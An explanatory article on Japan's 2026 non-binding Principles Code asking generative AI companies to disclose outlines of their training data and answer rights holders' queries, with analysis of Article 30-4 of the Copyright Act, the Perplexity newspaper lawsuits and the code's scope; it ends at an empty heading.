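# Japan's 2026 Principles Code on generative AI, training data and intellectual property

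## What did Japan adopt in August 2026?

On 25 August 2026, the Japanese government adopted the Principles Code, a non-binding document in which it asks companies that offer generative AI (software that produces text, images, program code and the like) to the public to be open about their training data and how they protect other people's intellectual property. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, the cabinet-level body for policy on copyright, patents and similar rights, published it the same day. The code is fourteen pages long in Japanese and came with a provisional English translation and a set of sample disclosures, according to *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026), a notice from the National Diet Library's news service, カレントアウェアネス・ポータル.

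The code has three principles. Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its models, its training data, the programs that collected the data and its safeguards against infringement. Under Principle 2, it answers questions from rights holders who are in legal proceedings, or preparing them, about whether particular web addresses or similar identifiers are in its training data. Under Principle 3, it answers the same kind of question from users whose AI-generated output resembles an existing work. A company that does not follow a principle publicly explains why.

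Onoda Kimi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the adoption at her press conference that day. 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, quotes her as hoping for a virtuous circle in which people can use generative AI safely and without worry, so that use grows and drives further development. This argument concerns public confidence and includes no promise of payment or a veto for creators. She also said that ministers might consider additional steps if circumstances called for them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). Her newsletter to constituents, *国政報告レポート* (小野田, 2025), listed both AI strategy and intellectual property strategy among her portfolios.

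### How a model learns from other people's work

To build a generative model, a developer first gathers a very large collection of text, images, sound or video, called training data. Much of it usually comes from the open web, and some comes from archives that the developer pays for or datasets that other organisations have compiled. Copyright law is relevant because a developer cannot train a model on a newspaper article or a drawing without copying it, at least temporarily.

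To train a text model, a program cuts text into short pieces, gives the model a run of them and has it predict the next one. The program then compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that piece slightly more likely next time. Training a large model repeats this process an enormous number of times. Image models often learn by removing random speckle that a program has added to a picture, with a caption as a guide to what the picture shows.

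Training produces a file of numbers, often many billions of them. The numbers carry traces of the works used in training, and a model occasionally reproduces a passage or picture nearly intact. But the file doesn't contain the original works or a record of where each one came from. Google relied on this point in its first filing under the code, as 春夏冬 reports. The company may have kept the dataset and collection records outside the model, and whether it did matters more to anybody with a question about their own work.

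Two further techniques matter for reading the code. Fine-tuning is shorter, additional training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a company might train a general-purpose model further on legal contracts so that it drafts them better. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system responds to a user's question by searching a store of documents and adding relevant passages to the model's input. The model uses those passages to write its answer, but its numbers don't change. A magazine article can therefore shape an answer even if the model never trained on it. The outline under Principle 1 extends to data that companies use for retrieval, so a company cannot leave such material out merely because no training took place.

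A crawler is a program that collects material from the web. It copies a page, follows the links to other pages and repeats the process. Search engines have worked this way since the 1990s. A site owner who wants to keep crawlers away can add a small text file called robots.txt, which names particular crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should not visit. Two lines are enough to exclude one crawler from the whole site.

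Unlike a paywall, robots.txt stops only crawlers whose operators choose to respect it. It also identifies crawlers by name, so a site's owner has to know the name of the crawler they want to block. If a crawler collects pages for both a search engine and AI training, blocking it can make the site lose its place in search results. *AI学習は拒否、検索クロールは維持……Cloudflareの新機能「AI学習の不許可」 Google、Apple、Microsoftが対応* (岡田, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, offers a setting that lets owners allow such a crawler for search but refuse it for training. Refusing a crawler does not remove the pages it has already copied.

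This leaves rights holders with very little evidence to examine. The developer keeps the dataset on its own servers and may well regard its composition as a trade secret. A website owner can search the server logs for visits from known crawlers, but a visit does not prove that the page was used for training, and an illustrator who posts on someone else's platform has no logs to search. Copies of popular works also circulate on fan sites and pirate sites, so a developer may have a manga chapter without ever having crawled the publisher's site. A suspiciously similar output is only a hint, because the user may have put the original into the prompt or the resemblance may be chance. The developer holds the evidence that would settle the matter, if it still exists, and Principles 2 and 3 address this imbalance.

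### Comply or explain

The code is soft law, meaning rules that a public body writes down and expects people to follow but that no court will enforce as such. An official of the secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that drafted the code, described it in those terms at a meeting on 18 August 2026, according to the minutes in 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). The code works by "comply or explain". Suppose the residents' association of an apartment block asks everyone either to keep bicycles in the basement or to post a note in the lobby explaining why they don't. A resident whose cargo bike doesn't fit down the stairs does what the association asked by posting a note that says so. A resident who writes that the basement is inconvenient isn't fined either, but the neighbours can read his reason and judge it. If a resident does neither, the association can only try to persuade him.

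The method came to Japan's AI policy from finance. The drafters name as a model the Stewardship Code, a 2014 set of principles for institutional investors; a sister code for listed companies took effect in 2015. The results in finance have been mixed. In its *コーポレートガバナンス改革の実質化に向けたアクション・プログラム 2025*, published in June 2025, the Financial Services Agency (金融庁) saw some progress over roughly ten years but passed on the criticism that companies and investors needed to get beyond merely formal responses. Supporters of the AI code ought to worry that an illustrator who dislikes an AI developer's explanation has no comparable way to put pressure on the developer, whereas an investor who dislikes a company's explanation can sell the shares or vote against the board.

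Publicity may still give the code some force. In *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, seminar slides on the August draft, the lawyer 渡邉 (2026) warns corporate legal departments that they cannot ignore the code, even though it has no penalties or compulsory disclosure, because the government publishes a list of the companies that accept it, which customers and business partners can check. He sees the code as a test of what a company can explain when asked, rather than a way to eliminate infringement.

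### The AI Promotion Act and the bodies involved

The code's opening lines invoke the spirit of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on the research, development and use of AI, but the connection is loose because the Act mostly sets tasks for the state. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI, issue guidelines, support research and training, and study cases in which the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights. Copyright appears once, in Article 3(4), which lists infringement with crime and leaks of personal information as things that improper development or use of AI could make easier. The remedy it provides is transparency and "other necessary measures". The Act gives copyright owners no new rights and places no new duties towards them on AI developers.

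One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) counts 28 articles in the Act, of which in substance only Article 7 addresses companies, and no penalties. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must" cooperate with the government's measures. Even if the code counts as such a measure, this duty probably does not oblige companies to follow it, because the code states that it is not a legally binding norm and the Act sets no consequence for breaching Article 7. The law firm still warns its clients against concluding that they can do nothing, because guidelines cover what the Act leaves open and the government committed in its second basic plan, of July 2026, to keep the whole arrangement, including the Act, under active review.

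Sources differ on when the Act took effect, mainly because it did so in stages. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and the government promulgated it on 4 June. Most of it took effect that day, but the chapters on the basic plan and a new AI Strategic Headquarters took effect later, by cabinet order. The Cabinet Office's page, 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives 1 September 2025 as the date of full effect. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru gave the same date when the new headquarters first met on 12 September, according to the minutes of 人工知能戦略本部 (2025). At that meeting Kiuchi Minoru, who then held both the AI and the intellectual property portfolios, said that the Act's approach of encouraging innovation while dealing with risk should also guide the protection and use of intellectual property, and the August 2026 code follows that approach closely.

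The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters published the code. It is easily confused with the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs. The Cabinet Office Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office (the secretariat) does the daily work. It drafted the text, supplies the forms and keeps the public list of companies that accept the code, but it does not review what they submit. The Cabinet Office's study group on intellectual property rights in the AI era, an expert panel chaired by Watanabe Toshiya, discussed the drafts. The panel has met since 2023 and held its thirteenth meeting a week before the adoption.

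A separate office, the copyright division of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, handles copyright law itself. In July 2024 the division issued practical advice on AI, 文化庁's *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024), which covers only copyright and refers readers with other questions to the panel's interim report and two ministries' general AI guidelines. Companies in Japan therefore have several sets of official advice to read, and the Principles Code is the newest.

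### Two common misreadings

Some press reports have made the code sound stricter than it is. *日本公布AI草案，敦促开发者披露训练数据* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology news report on the draft, opened by stating that Japan was requiring (要求) developers to disclose their training data, and did not mention until two paragraphs later that the draft had no legal force. The official English translation, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (the repeated "Protection" is in the original), can mislead readers in the same way, because it says that the document "requires compliance with or explanation regarding" the principles. The Japanese verb in the text that went to the panel on 18 August, 内閣府's *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）*, is 求める, which here means "asks for". The Japanese text does use firmer language elsewhere, with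 one heading referring to principles that all businesses in scope "should observe". The government plainly wants companies to disclose, but it has not obliged them to do so.

The other mistake is to overestimate how much a company would disclose. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, wrote that the guidelines centre on urging providers "to disclose the data used to train their AI models", which a reader could take to mean a catalogue of works, or even the data themselves. Principle 1 calls for an outline (概要) of what kinds of data the company used, whether it crawled the web, bought private datasets or used public ones, and whether any of the material was synthetic (generated by a computer). A developer could follow it fully without naming any individual work. The secretariat's sample answers, in 内閣府's *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）概要開示対象事項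 具体例*, indicate the level of detail expected. For the design of the model, the example is "Transformer architecture", the name of a type of neural network that many companies use.

The individual questions under Principles 2 and 3 do not quite fill that gap either. In the drafters' typical case, an artist gives the address of the page that carries her work, and the company answers whether its crawler covered that website's domain, or whether the domain was a source for data it got from others. A footnote adds that the procedure is not meant for asking whether the crawler's targets included the work itself. A Kyodo report on the draft, Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, described the disclosure more broadly, as companies telling rights holders "whether copyrighted works are included in training data".

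## What does Japanese copyright law already allow AI developers to do?

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets developers copy works for AI training, in most cases without asking or paying the copyright owner. It covers commercial models as well as research. Japanese courts have barely begun to test its limits, and it doesn't excuse output that copies somebody's work. Because of those limits and the rules on output, a rights holder might want to know what a model was trained on.

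### Copying without enjoyment

Copyright covers particular acts, such as copying a work or transmitting it to the public, but not reading a book or remembering it. Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970) defines a work as "a creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments". Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let another person enjoy them.

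The article gives three examples of such purposes. The first is testing technology for recording works or for similar uses. The second is data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the words, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works. AI training normally counts as data analysis. The third is computer processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses. Other purposes can also qualify. A proviso removes the permission if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the type of work, its purpose and the manner of use.

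"Enjoy" (享受) has a technical meaning here. A legal subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, explained it in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (March 2024), the main official guidance on AI and copyright. To enjoy a work is to seek the intellectual or emotional satisfaction that comes from reading, watching or hearing it. Reading a grim news report to learn what happened therefore counts as enjoyment, but a manufacturer's copying of paintings to test a new camera does not.

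The justification is economic, since authors earn their money from people who want that satisfaction, and a copy that serves some other purpose doesn't cost them a sale. This argument is more convincing for the camera than for a language model, whose answers may compete with the articles it trained on. But the subcommittee thought that only enjoyment of the copied work counts, so a developer who hopes that users will enjoy the model's own pictures can still rely on the exception.

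Parliament passed Article 30-4 on 18 May 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. Japan had debated a general clause on copyright exceptions since 2007, according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, a journal article on the amendment. In April 2017, the government's copyright advisers decided against anything as open-ended as American fair use, under which courts weigh each use on its facts. They preferred several narrower provisions, graded by how much each kind of use could harm copyright owners. The most permissive grade, which includes Article 30-4, covers uses that normally do no harm.

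Before the 2018 amendment, a 2017 report for the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, which 内閣府's *ＡＩ生成物と著作権について* (2023) quotes, had recommended work on an exception that would let people share AI training data beyond the parties to a particular contract. An older provision, Article 47-7, already allowed copying for computer analysis, and the amendment made that permission broader and less tied to particular technologies.

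The exception in Article 30-4 is now very broad. In the Japan chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, lawyers at Abe, Ikubo & Katayama point out that a company can rely on it for profit-making work and can pass a dataset of other people's works to a third party. Copyright owners have no right to opt out, although they do under EU law. A developer also doesn't need to have had lawful access to the work.

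### Where the exception stops

The 2024 guidance isn't legally binding. The thirteen-member subcommittee, which included a judge from the intellectual property division of the Tokyo District Court, wrote that interpretation ultimately belongs to the courts. It published its views anyway because there were hardly any court judgments and both creators and companies were worried. According to Japan's Software Information Center (SOFTIC), the agency said the document refined the interpretation of existing law.

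Japanese copyright law clearly allows the copying involved in ordinary pre-training, the first and largest round of training. A developer copies works when it collects and cleans the dataset, and may copy them again when it feeds the dataset to the training program. Both steps serve data analysis. Copying a large number of works doesn't by itself exceed what is "necessary", because this kind of machine learning needs large amounts of data.

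Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because an act can have more than one purpose and the exception doesn't apply if any of them is enjoyment. The subcommittee gave the example of a company that deliberately overfits a model, training it so closely on certain works that it will reproduce them. The company is analysing data, but it also wants people to receive the original expression, so it needs permission.

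Suppose instead that the company fine-tunes an image model on forty drawings by one illustrator, and wants pictures that look like hers without reproducing any of them. Copyright does not protect a style (作風), as long as the style is only an idea. But the forty drawings may also share concrete creative expression, and a company that sets out to reproduce that expression falls outside Article 30-4. Whether the article applies therefore depends on the individual drawings and on the company's intent when it copied them, which an outsider can rarely observe. An occasional near copy in the model's output doesn't normally prove that the company intended to reproduce the shared expression, but a court has some reason to infer this if the model produces near copies remarkably often. Near copies that users deliberately provoked don't support that inference.

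The proviso can exclude copying from the exception even when the copying has no purpose of enjoyment. The subcommittee considered whether the use competes with the owner's existing market for the work or obstructs a future one. The standard example is a database arranged for computer analysis and offered for sale. A developer who copies it for training instead of buying it deprives the owner of a sale.

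The same reasoning can apply to a website. Suppose a newspaper lets anyone read its articles online and also sells access to an API, which lets programs fetch the articles in a form ready for analysis. A developer who copies the web pages instead may fall under the proviso if it copies enough of them to reproduce the creative selection or arrangement of the newspaper's database. Copying a few articles would not be enough.

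Robots.txt has less legal effect than many site owners probably assume. An owner's objection does not by itself defeat the exception, because a copyright exception allows use without consent. But if a site uses robots.txt to block AI crawlers, and its owner has a record of compiling or licensing databases for analysis, one can infer that the owner plans to sell such a database in future. The subcommittee thought that a developer who gets round the block and collects many pages could then be damaging that future market and lose the exception. It cited the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, which blocked AI crawlers and separately offered licences and APIs for text analysis. Blocking several of the main AI crawlers counts as evidence even if the site doesn't block them all.

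Some subcommittee members disputed this reasoning, doubting that circumventing the block would necessarily harm the future market, or that the proviso should apply even if it did. A comment on the draft guidance, posted on Meiji University's website (2024), cited the passage as an example of the subcommittee going too far into hypothetical disputes that courts should decide on real facts. The guidance also records an objection that harm to the market for a database isn't harm to the market for each work in it, so the author of a single article in the database could not necessarily rely on the proviso. An illustrator who blocks every crawler from her portfolio but has never sold a dataset gets little help from the guidance's reasoning.

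The subcommittee accepted that developers often cannot tell whether a file on the web is an infringing copy, and it did not exclude all such copies from Article 30-4. But it said developers should strictly refrain from collecting data from sites they know host pirated works. A developer who does so anyway is more likely to be liable later if the model's output infringes. Some members wanted to go further and treat knowing use of pirated copies as a factor in favour of applying the proviso to the training itself.

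The members disagreed most clearly about large-scale imitation. Suppose a model produces so many pictures in one artist's style that she loses commissions, though none of them copies her expression. The guidance's main position is that the proviso does not apply, because copyright does not protect style. A "certain number" of members thought this lost demand might still qualify as unreasonable prejudice. Many illustrators fear this loss more than literal copying. The official reading gives them almost no protection under copyright law, although general tort law might help in unusual cases.

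If the exception fails, and no other exception or licence applies, the training copies infringe copyright. The owner can seek an injunction without proving fault, and can seek damages if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Intentional infringement can also be a crime. A court could order the developer to remove the work from a dataset if the developer is likely to train on it again. An order to destroy the trained model is much less likely, because the subcommittee thought a model is not normally a copy of its training data, except when it is highly likely to generate something similar to the works it learned from. The subcommittee also found it hard to justify a statutory levy for creators, since in theory Article 30-4 covers only uses that don't normally harm their protected interests.

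### Services that retrieve articles

Retrieval-augmented services use documents while answering, so they need separate treatment. The operator first copies the documents into a searchable store, often by converting passages into vectors (lists of numbers that a program can compare). The subcommittee thought that Article 30-4 could cover this copying if the operator does not aim to output the documents' creative expression. Copyright does not protect facts, so a system might extract a company's profits from a news article without reproducing the journalist's wording. Article 30-4 does not apply if the aim is to output all or part of that wording.

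The operator may then rely on Article 47-5, which belongs to the second tier of the 2018 reform and covers uses that do only slight harm. It allows "minor" use of a work alongside the results of a computer search or analysis. Chambers gives the example of a search engine that shows a short snippet. The article's second paragraph allows the copying needed to prepare such a service, including copying to build its searchable database.

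Whether a use is minor depends on how much of the work appears, what proportion of the whole that is and how precisely it is displayed. The use must also be incidental to the service, so a company can't rely on Article 47-5 if it mainly offers other writers' expression. Showing one sentence from a long article next to a link looks minor. An answer that follows the article's wording closely enough to replace it is much harder to defend. The operator normally needs a licence for any use that is more than minor.

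Three Japanese newspaper groups are now suing the American company Perplexity over this kind of service, which Perplexity calls an answer engine. *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* (太田 and 佐々木, 2025) explains that it collects and summarises information from the web and shows users an answer instead of a conventional search engine's list of links. Readers who already have the answer have less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

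The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. RightsTech's *Japan's largest newspaper, Yomiuri Shimbun, sues Perplexity for copyright violations* (2025) describes the suit as the first copyright challenge to an AI company by a major Japanese news publisher. The newspaper alleges that Perplexity scraped its articles and reproduced them in answers without authorisation. According to OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026), it wants an injunction and about 2.1 billion yen in damages, and Perplexity disputes the claims.

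The Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, which publishes Japan's biggest financial newspaper, filed a joint suit in the same court on 26 August. They want an injunction and 2.2 billion yen each (about $15 million at the time), as Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025) reported. They allege that Perplexity copied and stored their articles, ignored robots.txt and damaged their credibility by attributing inaccurate summaries to them, according to *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) reports that Perplexity disputes these claims as well.

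Both suits were still pending when Chambers updated its guide on 2 September 2026. The guide expects them to reduce the uncertainty about the Article 30-4 proviso, and reports few, if any, Japanese decisions that directly address a model's memorisation of works or the similarity of its output to them. The newspapers' reliance on robots.txt could let the court accept or reject the subcommittee's inference about future database sales. However, the court could decide the suits on the answers alone, without ruling on ordinary pre-training.

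Perplexity is an American company, which raises the question of which country's law applies. According to the subcommittee, Japanese law is more likely to apply if the data-collection program or the model runs on a server in Japan, or if the service sends users in Japan output that contains existing works. A company that crawls and trains entirely abroad may therefore have to justify its training under foreign law, where Article 30-4 does not apply, and still have to defend the output it shows users in Japan under Japanese law.

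### An illustrator finds a near copy

AI output can infringe copyright even when the training was lawful. Japanese courts find infringement when a later work is similar to an earlier one and its maker relied on the earlier one, and the subcommittee applied the same two tests to AI output. Under a 2001 Supreme Court judgment, works are similar only if one can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier work's expression in the later one. Because reliance (依拠) is also required, two people who draw the same picture by coincidence don't infringe each other's copyright.

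Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a fox in a yellow raincoat on her website. A year later she sees nearly the same fox on a carton of iced tea. The drinks company's designer made the picture with an image generator and says he has never seen her work. She sues the company.

She first has to show that her drawing is a work, that she owns the copyright and that the company made a relevant use of it, for instance by reproducing it on cartons. This should be fairly easy. She also has to show similarity, and sharing the idea of a fox in a raincoat isn't enough, since anyone may draw one. But she has a good case if the carton repeats the tilt of the head, the folds of the coat and the way the tail curls round an umbrella.

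Reliance depends on whether the designer knew her drawing and whether the model was trained on it. If he uploaded the drawing or typed its title, he knew the work, and reliance is easy to find. If he had never seen it but the developer had trained the model on it, the subcommittee would normally presume reliance, because the drawing had in fact been fed into the system he used. If he had never seen it and the model had not been trained on it, the resemblance is a coincidence and there is no infringement, however similar the two foxes are.

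The contents of a dataset can therefore decide whether there was an infringement, even if the two pictures and the designer's honesty are unchanged. The illustrator may not need to see the dataset, because a court can infer reliance from a very high degree of similarity or from evidence that the designer had an opportunity to see her drawing. The drinks company then has to rebut that inference, for example by showing that the model never trained on the drawing. Neither side is likely to have that information, because the developer holds it.

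A disclosure under the code could help her here. If the developer confirms that its crawler covered her site's domain, her argument for reliance becomes stronger, though not conclusive. A negative answer would weaken her case but not defeat it, since the drawing could have reached the dataset by another route. The code helps the designer less, because a user who asks under Principle 3 must promise not to use the answer in litigation.

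Even with proof that the model trained on the drawing, the company could argue that the system cannot output the creative expression of its training works, perhaps because a filter blocks anything too close to them. The subcommittee accepted that this could defeat the presumption of reliance. Some members disagreed because they considered training on the work to be reliance regardless of any later filter, and thought the filter shows only that the user wasn't negligent. The company would have some trouble convincing a judge that the filter works, because a near copy of the drawing already appears on a tea carton.

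If the illustrator meets both tests, she can stop the company from using the picture even if no one was at fault. To get damages, she must also show intent or negligence. A company that did not know about her drawing might avoid damages but still have to pay a reasonable licence fee as unjust enrichment.

The person who uses the generator is normally the one who infringes, but courts can treat a business as the infringer when it bears the real responsibility for the act. A developer is more likely to be held responsible if its system often generates infringing material, or if the developer knew that this was likely and took no steps to prevent it. Effective safeguards reduce the risk, so several of the measures that companies report under Principle 1 could become relevant in court.

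In that second dispute, the developer might invoke Article 30-4 for its training copies. According to Chambers, the developer would then have to prove that it had no purpose of enjoyment. The owner can reply that the proviso applies, but she would have to prove that the use unreasonably prejudiced her interests.

### What the code leaves alone

The government has added to the advice since March 2024 without reversing it. The July 2024 checklist from the Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁) sorts the recommended precautions by role. The agency and the economy ministry also run a network in which rights holders and developers discuss licensing, but Chambers found few public examples of licences for training content and no established market practice. On legislation, the annual intellectual property plan of June 2026 set up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, according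 to *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026). Stronger remedies would help owners whose rights a developer has infringed, but would not by themselves make more kinds of training an infringement. Some creators want Article 30-4 itself changed, but it still had no opt-out in September 2026.

The Principles Code is not binding, so it cannot narrow or widen a statutory exception. A company can therefore train lawfully even if it refuses every disclosure request, and following all three principles does not guarantee that it avoids infringement.

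Under Principle 1 of the code, companies report on their efforts not to infringe other people's intellectual property when they use data, including for training. In January 2026 BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked the government to delete similar language from the draft or state that it did not apply to lawful training. BSA feared that readers would take training on copyrighted works to be an infringement in itself. The government kept the passage. The fear seems exaggerated legally, since the Copyright Act still determines what counts as infringement. But BSA had a point about public perception, because a reader who has never heard of Article 30-4 could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

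The code goes further than the law on some subjects. Companies are to report whether their crawlers obey robots.txt, even where ignoring it would be legal, and what they do to avoid pirate sites. They are also to publish the names of their crawlers, a practice the subcommittee had already called desirable in 2024. If a site owner who sells databases blocks those crawlers, the block may later serve as evidence that the proviso applies.

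Disclosure is not an admission of infringement. A developer who confirms that it crawled a website has confirmed an act that Article 30-4 usually permits. Nor is disclosure a licence, because the owner who receives the answer has not agreed to anything. The facts in the answer may still matter in court, where they could help show reliance or show that the developer knew it was collecting from a pirate site. A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret by answering in detail, so Chambers advises companies to keep to summaries or reasonable explanations.

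A rights holder who gets an unhelpful answer, or none, can still use every legal option that existed before the code. The Cabinet Office's translation of the code mentions two from the Code of Civil Procedure: sending the other party written questions under Article 163, and asking the court under Article 221 to order someone to produce documents. The illustrator with the fox could make an Article 221 request against a developer she has not sued, but she would have to persuade a judge that she needs the records, and the request would only help if the developer had kept them.

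## Which companies does the code apply to?

The code applies to any corporation or individual, in Japan or abroad, that offers generative AI to the public, whether they built the system or put another company's system into their own product. It normally doesn't apply to a company that only uses AI in-house. It is harder to tell whether the code covers firms that adapt a general model for particular customers, and most of its exclusions are meant for such firms.

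### Developers, providers and "the public"

A developer builds a generative AI system and has "substantially" (実質的に) offered it to the public. Such a system is based on a model that can generate text, images, programs or the like. A provider has offered the public a service that builds such a system into an application, a product, an existing system or a business process. The maker of a photo-editing app that uses another firm's image model is therefore a provider, even though it did not train the model. 渡邉 warns companies that they cannot dismiss the code just because an outside vendor made the AI.

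The code applies to developers regardless of their purpose. Under its wording, a student who trains a small model and posts it for free download is a developer. An earlier draft had an exception for open-source software, but the secretariat deleted it after both businesses and rights holders questioned it.

The Cabinet Office's Japanese draft of 18 August 2026 defines "the public" as unspecified people or a large number of specified people. A subscription service with thousands of registered members therefore serves the public, but a tool shared by ten named architects does not. The Cabinet Office's English translation uses the phrase "unspecified individuals or specific groups", which would wrongly include the ten architects.

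The drafters do not define "substantially", but earlier wording suggests what they meant. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) consultation draft of December 2025 defined a developer as anyone who had offered "all or part" of a system to the public, a scope that BSA called markedly broad. The Cabinet Office's first draft, from earlier that month, was not even limited to generative AI. By replacing "all or part" with "substantially", the drafters seem to have wanted to exclude companies that supply only a component, but still cover any company that in reality offers the whole system.

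### Contractors and researchers

A contractor is not normally a developer if it does only part of a developer's work, such as collecting data or training a model, and delivers the result to that developer. The same goes for a contractor that handles only part of the testing, integration, operation or user support for a generative AI business. A firm that labels photographs for a model maker has nothing to publish under the code. (In the English translation these contractors appear as "individuals", but the Japanese word, 者, includes companies.)

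A contractor loses this exemption if it has in effect offered the system or service to the public itself. 渡邉 advises contractors to settle in the contract whether they deliver a product to the client or run a service under their own name, because a company that runs the service may well count as a generative AI business.

Researchers who release nothing to the public also fall outside the code. A laboratory can train a model on any material the law allows and keep it in-house without publishing an outline. The laboratory becomes a developer under the code only when it offers the system to the public.

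### A model built on one client's data

The drafters explain their exclusion for private data with a hypothetical chain of companies. Company A offers a general-purpose model to the public, so the code applies to it. Company B licenses the model and adapts it for Company C, using data that C supplies. Suppose C runs ferries and the data are its timetables, fare rules and staff manuals. B does not count as a generative AI business when it delivers the finished assistant to C, and neither does C if it offers the assistant to its customers as a chatbot.

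The example is based on a rule that exempts a company if it specialises a system using only the data of one company or person and offers the system only to that data holder or to a "limited circle" (限られた範囲の者) that the data holder designates. A corporate group or an association can use its members' data in the same way if the members who supplied it agreed. 渡邉 recommends that groups put this agreement in writing. The English translation omits the limited circle from one sentence about groups, so a reader could infer that a group may offer such a system to anyone, which the Japanese draft did not allow.

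The exclusion makes sense for the ferry company's own manuals, since illustrators and novelists have little interest in them. But B's assistant runs on A's model, which may have been trained on a large part of the web. The drafters therefore exempt B only if the system generates its output solely from C's data. Hardly any product based on a language model could meet that condition literally, because the training of A's model affects every sentence the assistant produces. 渡邉 tells companies to apply the condition carefully even to ordinary retrieval systems, since the underlying model may contribute to the answer.

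A more workable reading is that the assistant must take the substance of its answers from C's documents, while A accounts for the general model. That would probably exempt a chatbot that answers only questions about ferries. If it also writes poems on request, it would not be exempt even under this more lenient reading.

It is also unclear which data count. The general rule covers data that a company "holds" (保有する), whether or not it owns them. In the Japanese version of the example, C supplies data that it holds about itself, a detail missing from the English. Suppose the ferry company also keeps a folder of travel writing that its staff have copied from magazines. It holds those articles, but they are not about the company. The drafters don't say whether an assistant built on that folder would be exempt, which matters more to rights holders than the treatment of the timetables.

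### A version for a whole industry

The result changes when a company sells an adapted model to a whole industry. In the drafters' next example, Company D offers a general-purpose model to the public. Company E licenses it, builds a version for one industry and supplies that version to Companies F, G and H. The Japanese draft states that E is a generative AI business, but the English translation omits this. The code can therefore apply to a company that sells only to other businesses.

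E answers only for what it added to D's model. 渡邉 gives extra training data, documents for retrieval and filters as examples. If E sells an assistant to veterinary clinics and has added drug handbooks and case notes, it describes those and leaves D to describe the general model's training data. This division is reasonable because E may know very little about that data. However, the drafters assume that D follows the principles. If D ignores the code, E can comply fully and still nobody will account for most of the material. 渡邉 suggests that companies like E check what the model maker has published and refer to it in their own disclosures.

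A developer can build a shared system for companies in one industry without coming under the code. In the last lettered example, four competitors, I to L, supply their own data to a developer. It builds a system that generates output only from those data and provides the system only to those four companies. The developer is not a generative AI business under the code. If it sold the system to a fifth company that had contributed no data, it would presumably lose the exemption.

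### Why only industry systems can be "low-risk"

The code also exempts an industry-specific system if it is extremely unlikely to produce infringing content. To qualify, the system must produce one of two kinds of output "at an extremely high frequency". One is content in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work, a phrase close to the Supreme Court's test for similarity. The other is content that is only statistics, inferences or similar aids to a decision. 渡邉 thinks the exemption fits credit scoring, fault detection and demand forecasting well, but will be hard to claim for tools that generate text, pictures or program code.

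At the expert panel's meeting on 18 August, several members asked why the exclusion was limited to particular industries. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Jun Okada could not see the logic of the limit and expected companies to ask about it. Ueno asked whether a service for the general public would also fall outside the code if it almost never produced infringing content. He suggested that if low risk justified the exemption, it should apply whoever the customers were. The secretariat first explained that a company serving a single industry can still be offering its system to the public, which did not answer his question. When he asked again, an official replied that the industry condition applied to the whole provision.

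Takenaka, another member, supported the new text. Takenaka had worried that the code would cover data for physical AI (AI that operates robots and other machines), even though such data carried little risk of copyright infringement. Tamura replied that physical AI need not be specific to one industry, and that innovation toward more general-purpose systems would be desirable. He proposed moving part of the exclusion out from under the industry heading.

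The secretariat gave two reasons for keeping the industry condition, and Tamura did not press the point. First, it expected companies to develop physical AI industry by industry for now, and it could revise the code if that changed. Second, it had drawn the low-risk category quite broadly and feared that companies would use the category as a loophole if the condition were removed.

The better reason is the fear of a loophole. Most answers from an ordinary chatbot probably don't reproduce anyone's creative expression, so its maker could claim to meet the "extremely high frequency" test and fall outside the code. But the drafters could have closed this loophole with a stricter test for the output. Under their text, the maker of a warehouse robot can use the exclusion, but the maker of an equally low-risk household robot cannot. The household robot's maker might still argue that its model is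 not generative AI, since the definition names text, images and programs but not movements.

### How limited is a "limited circle"?

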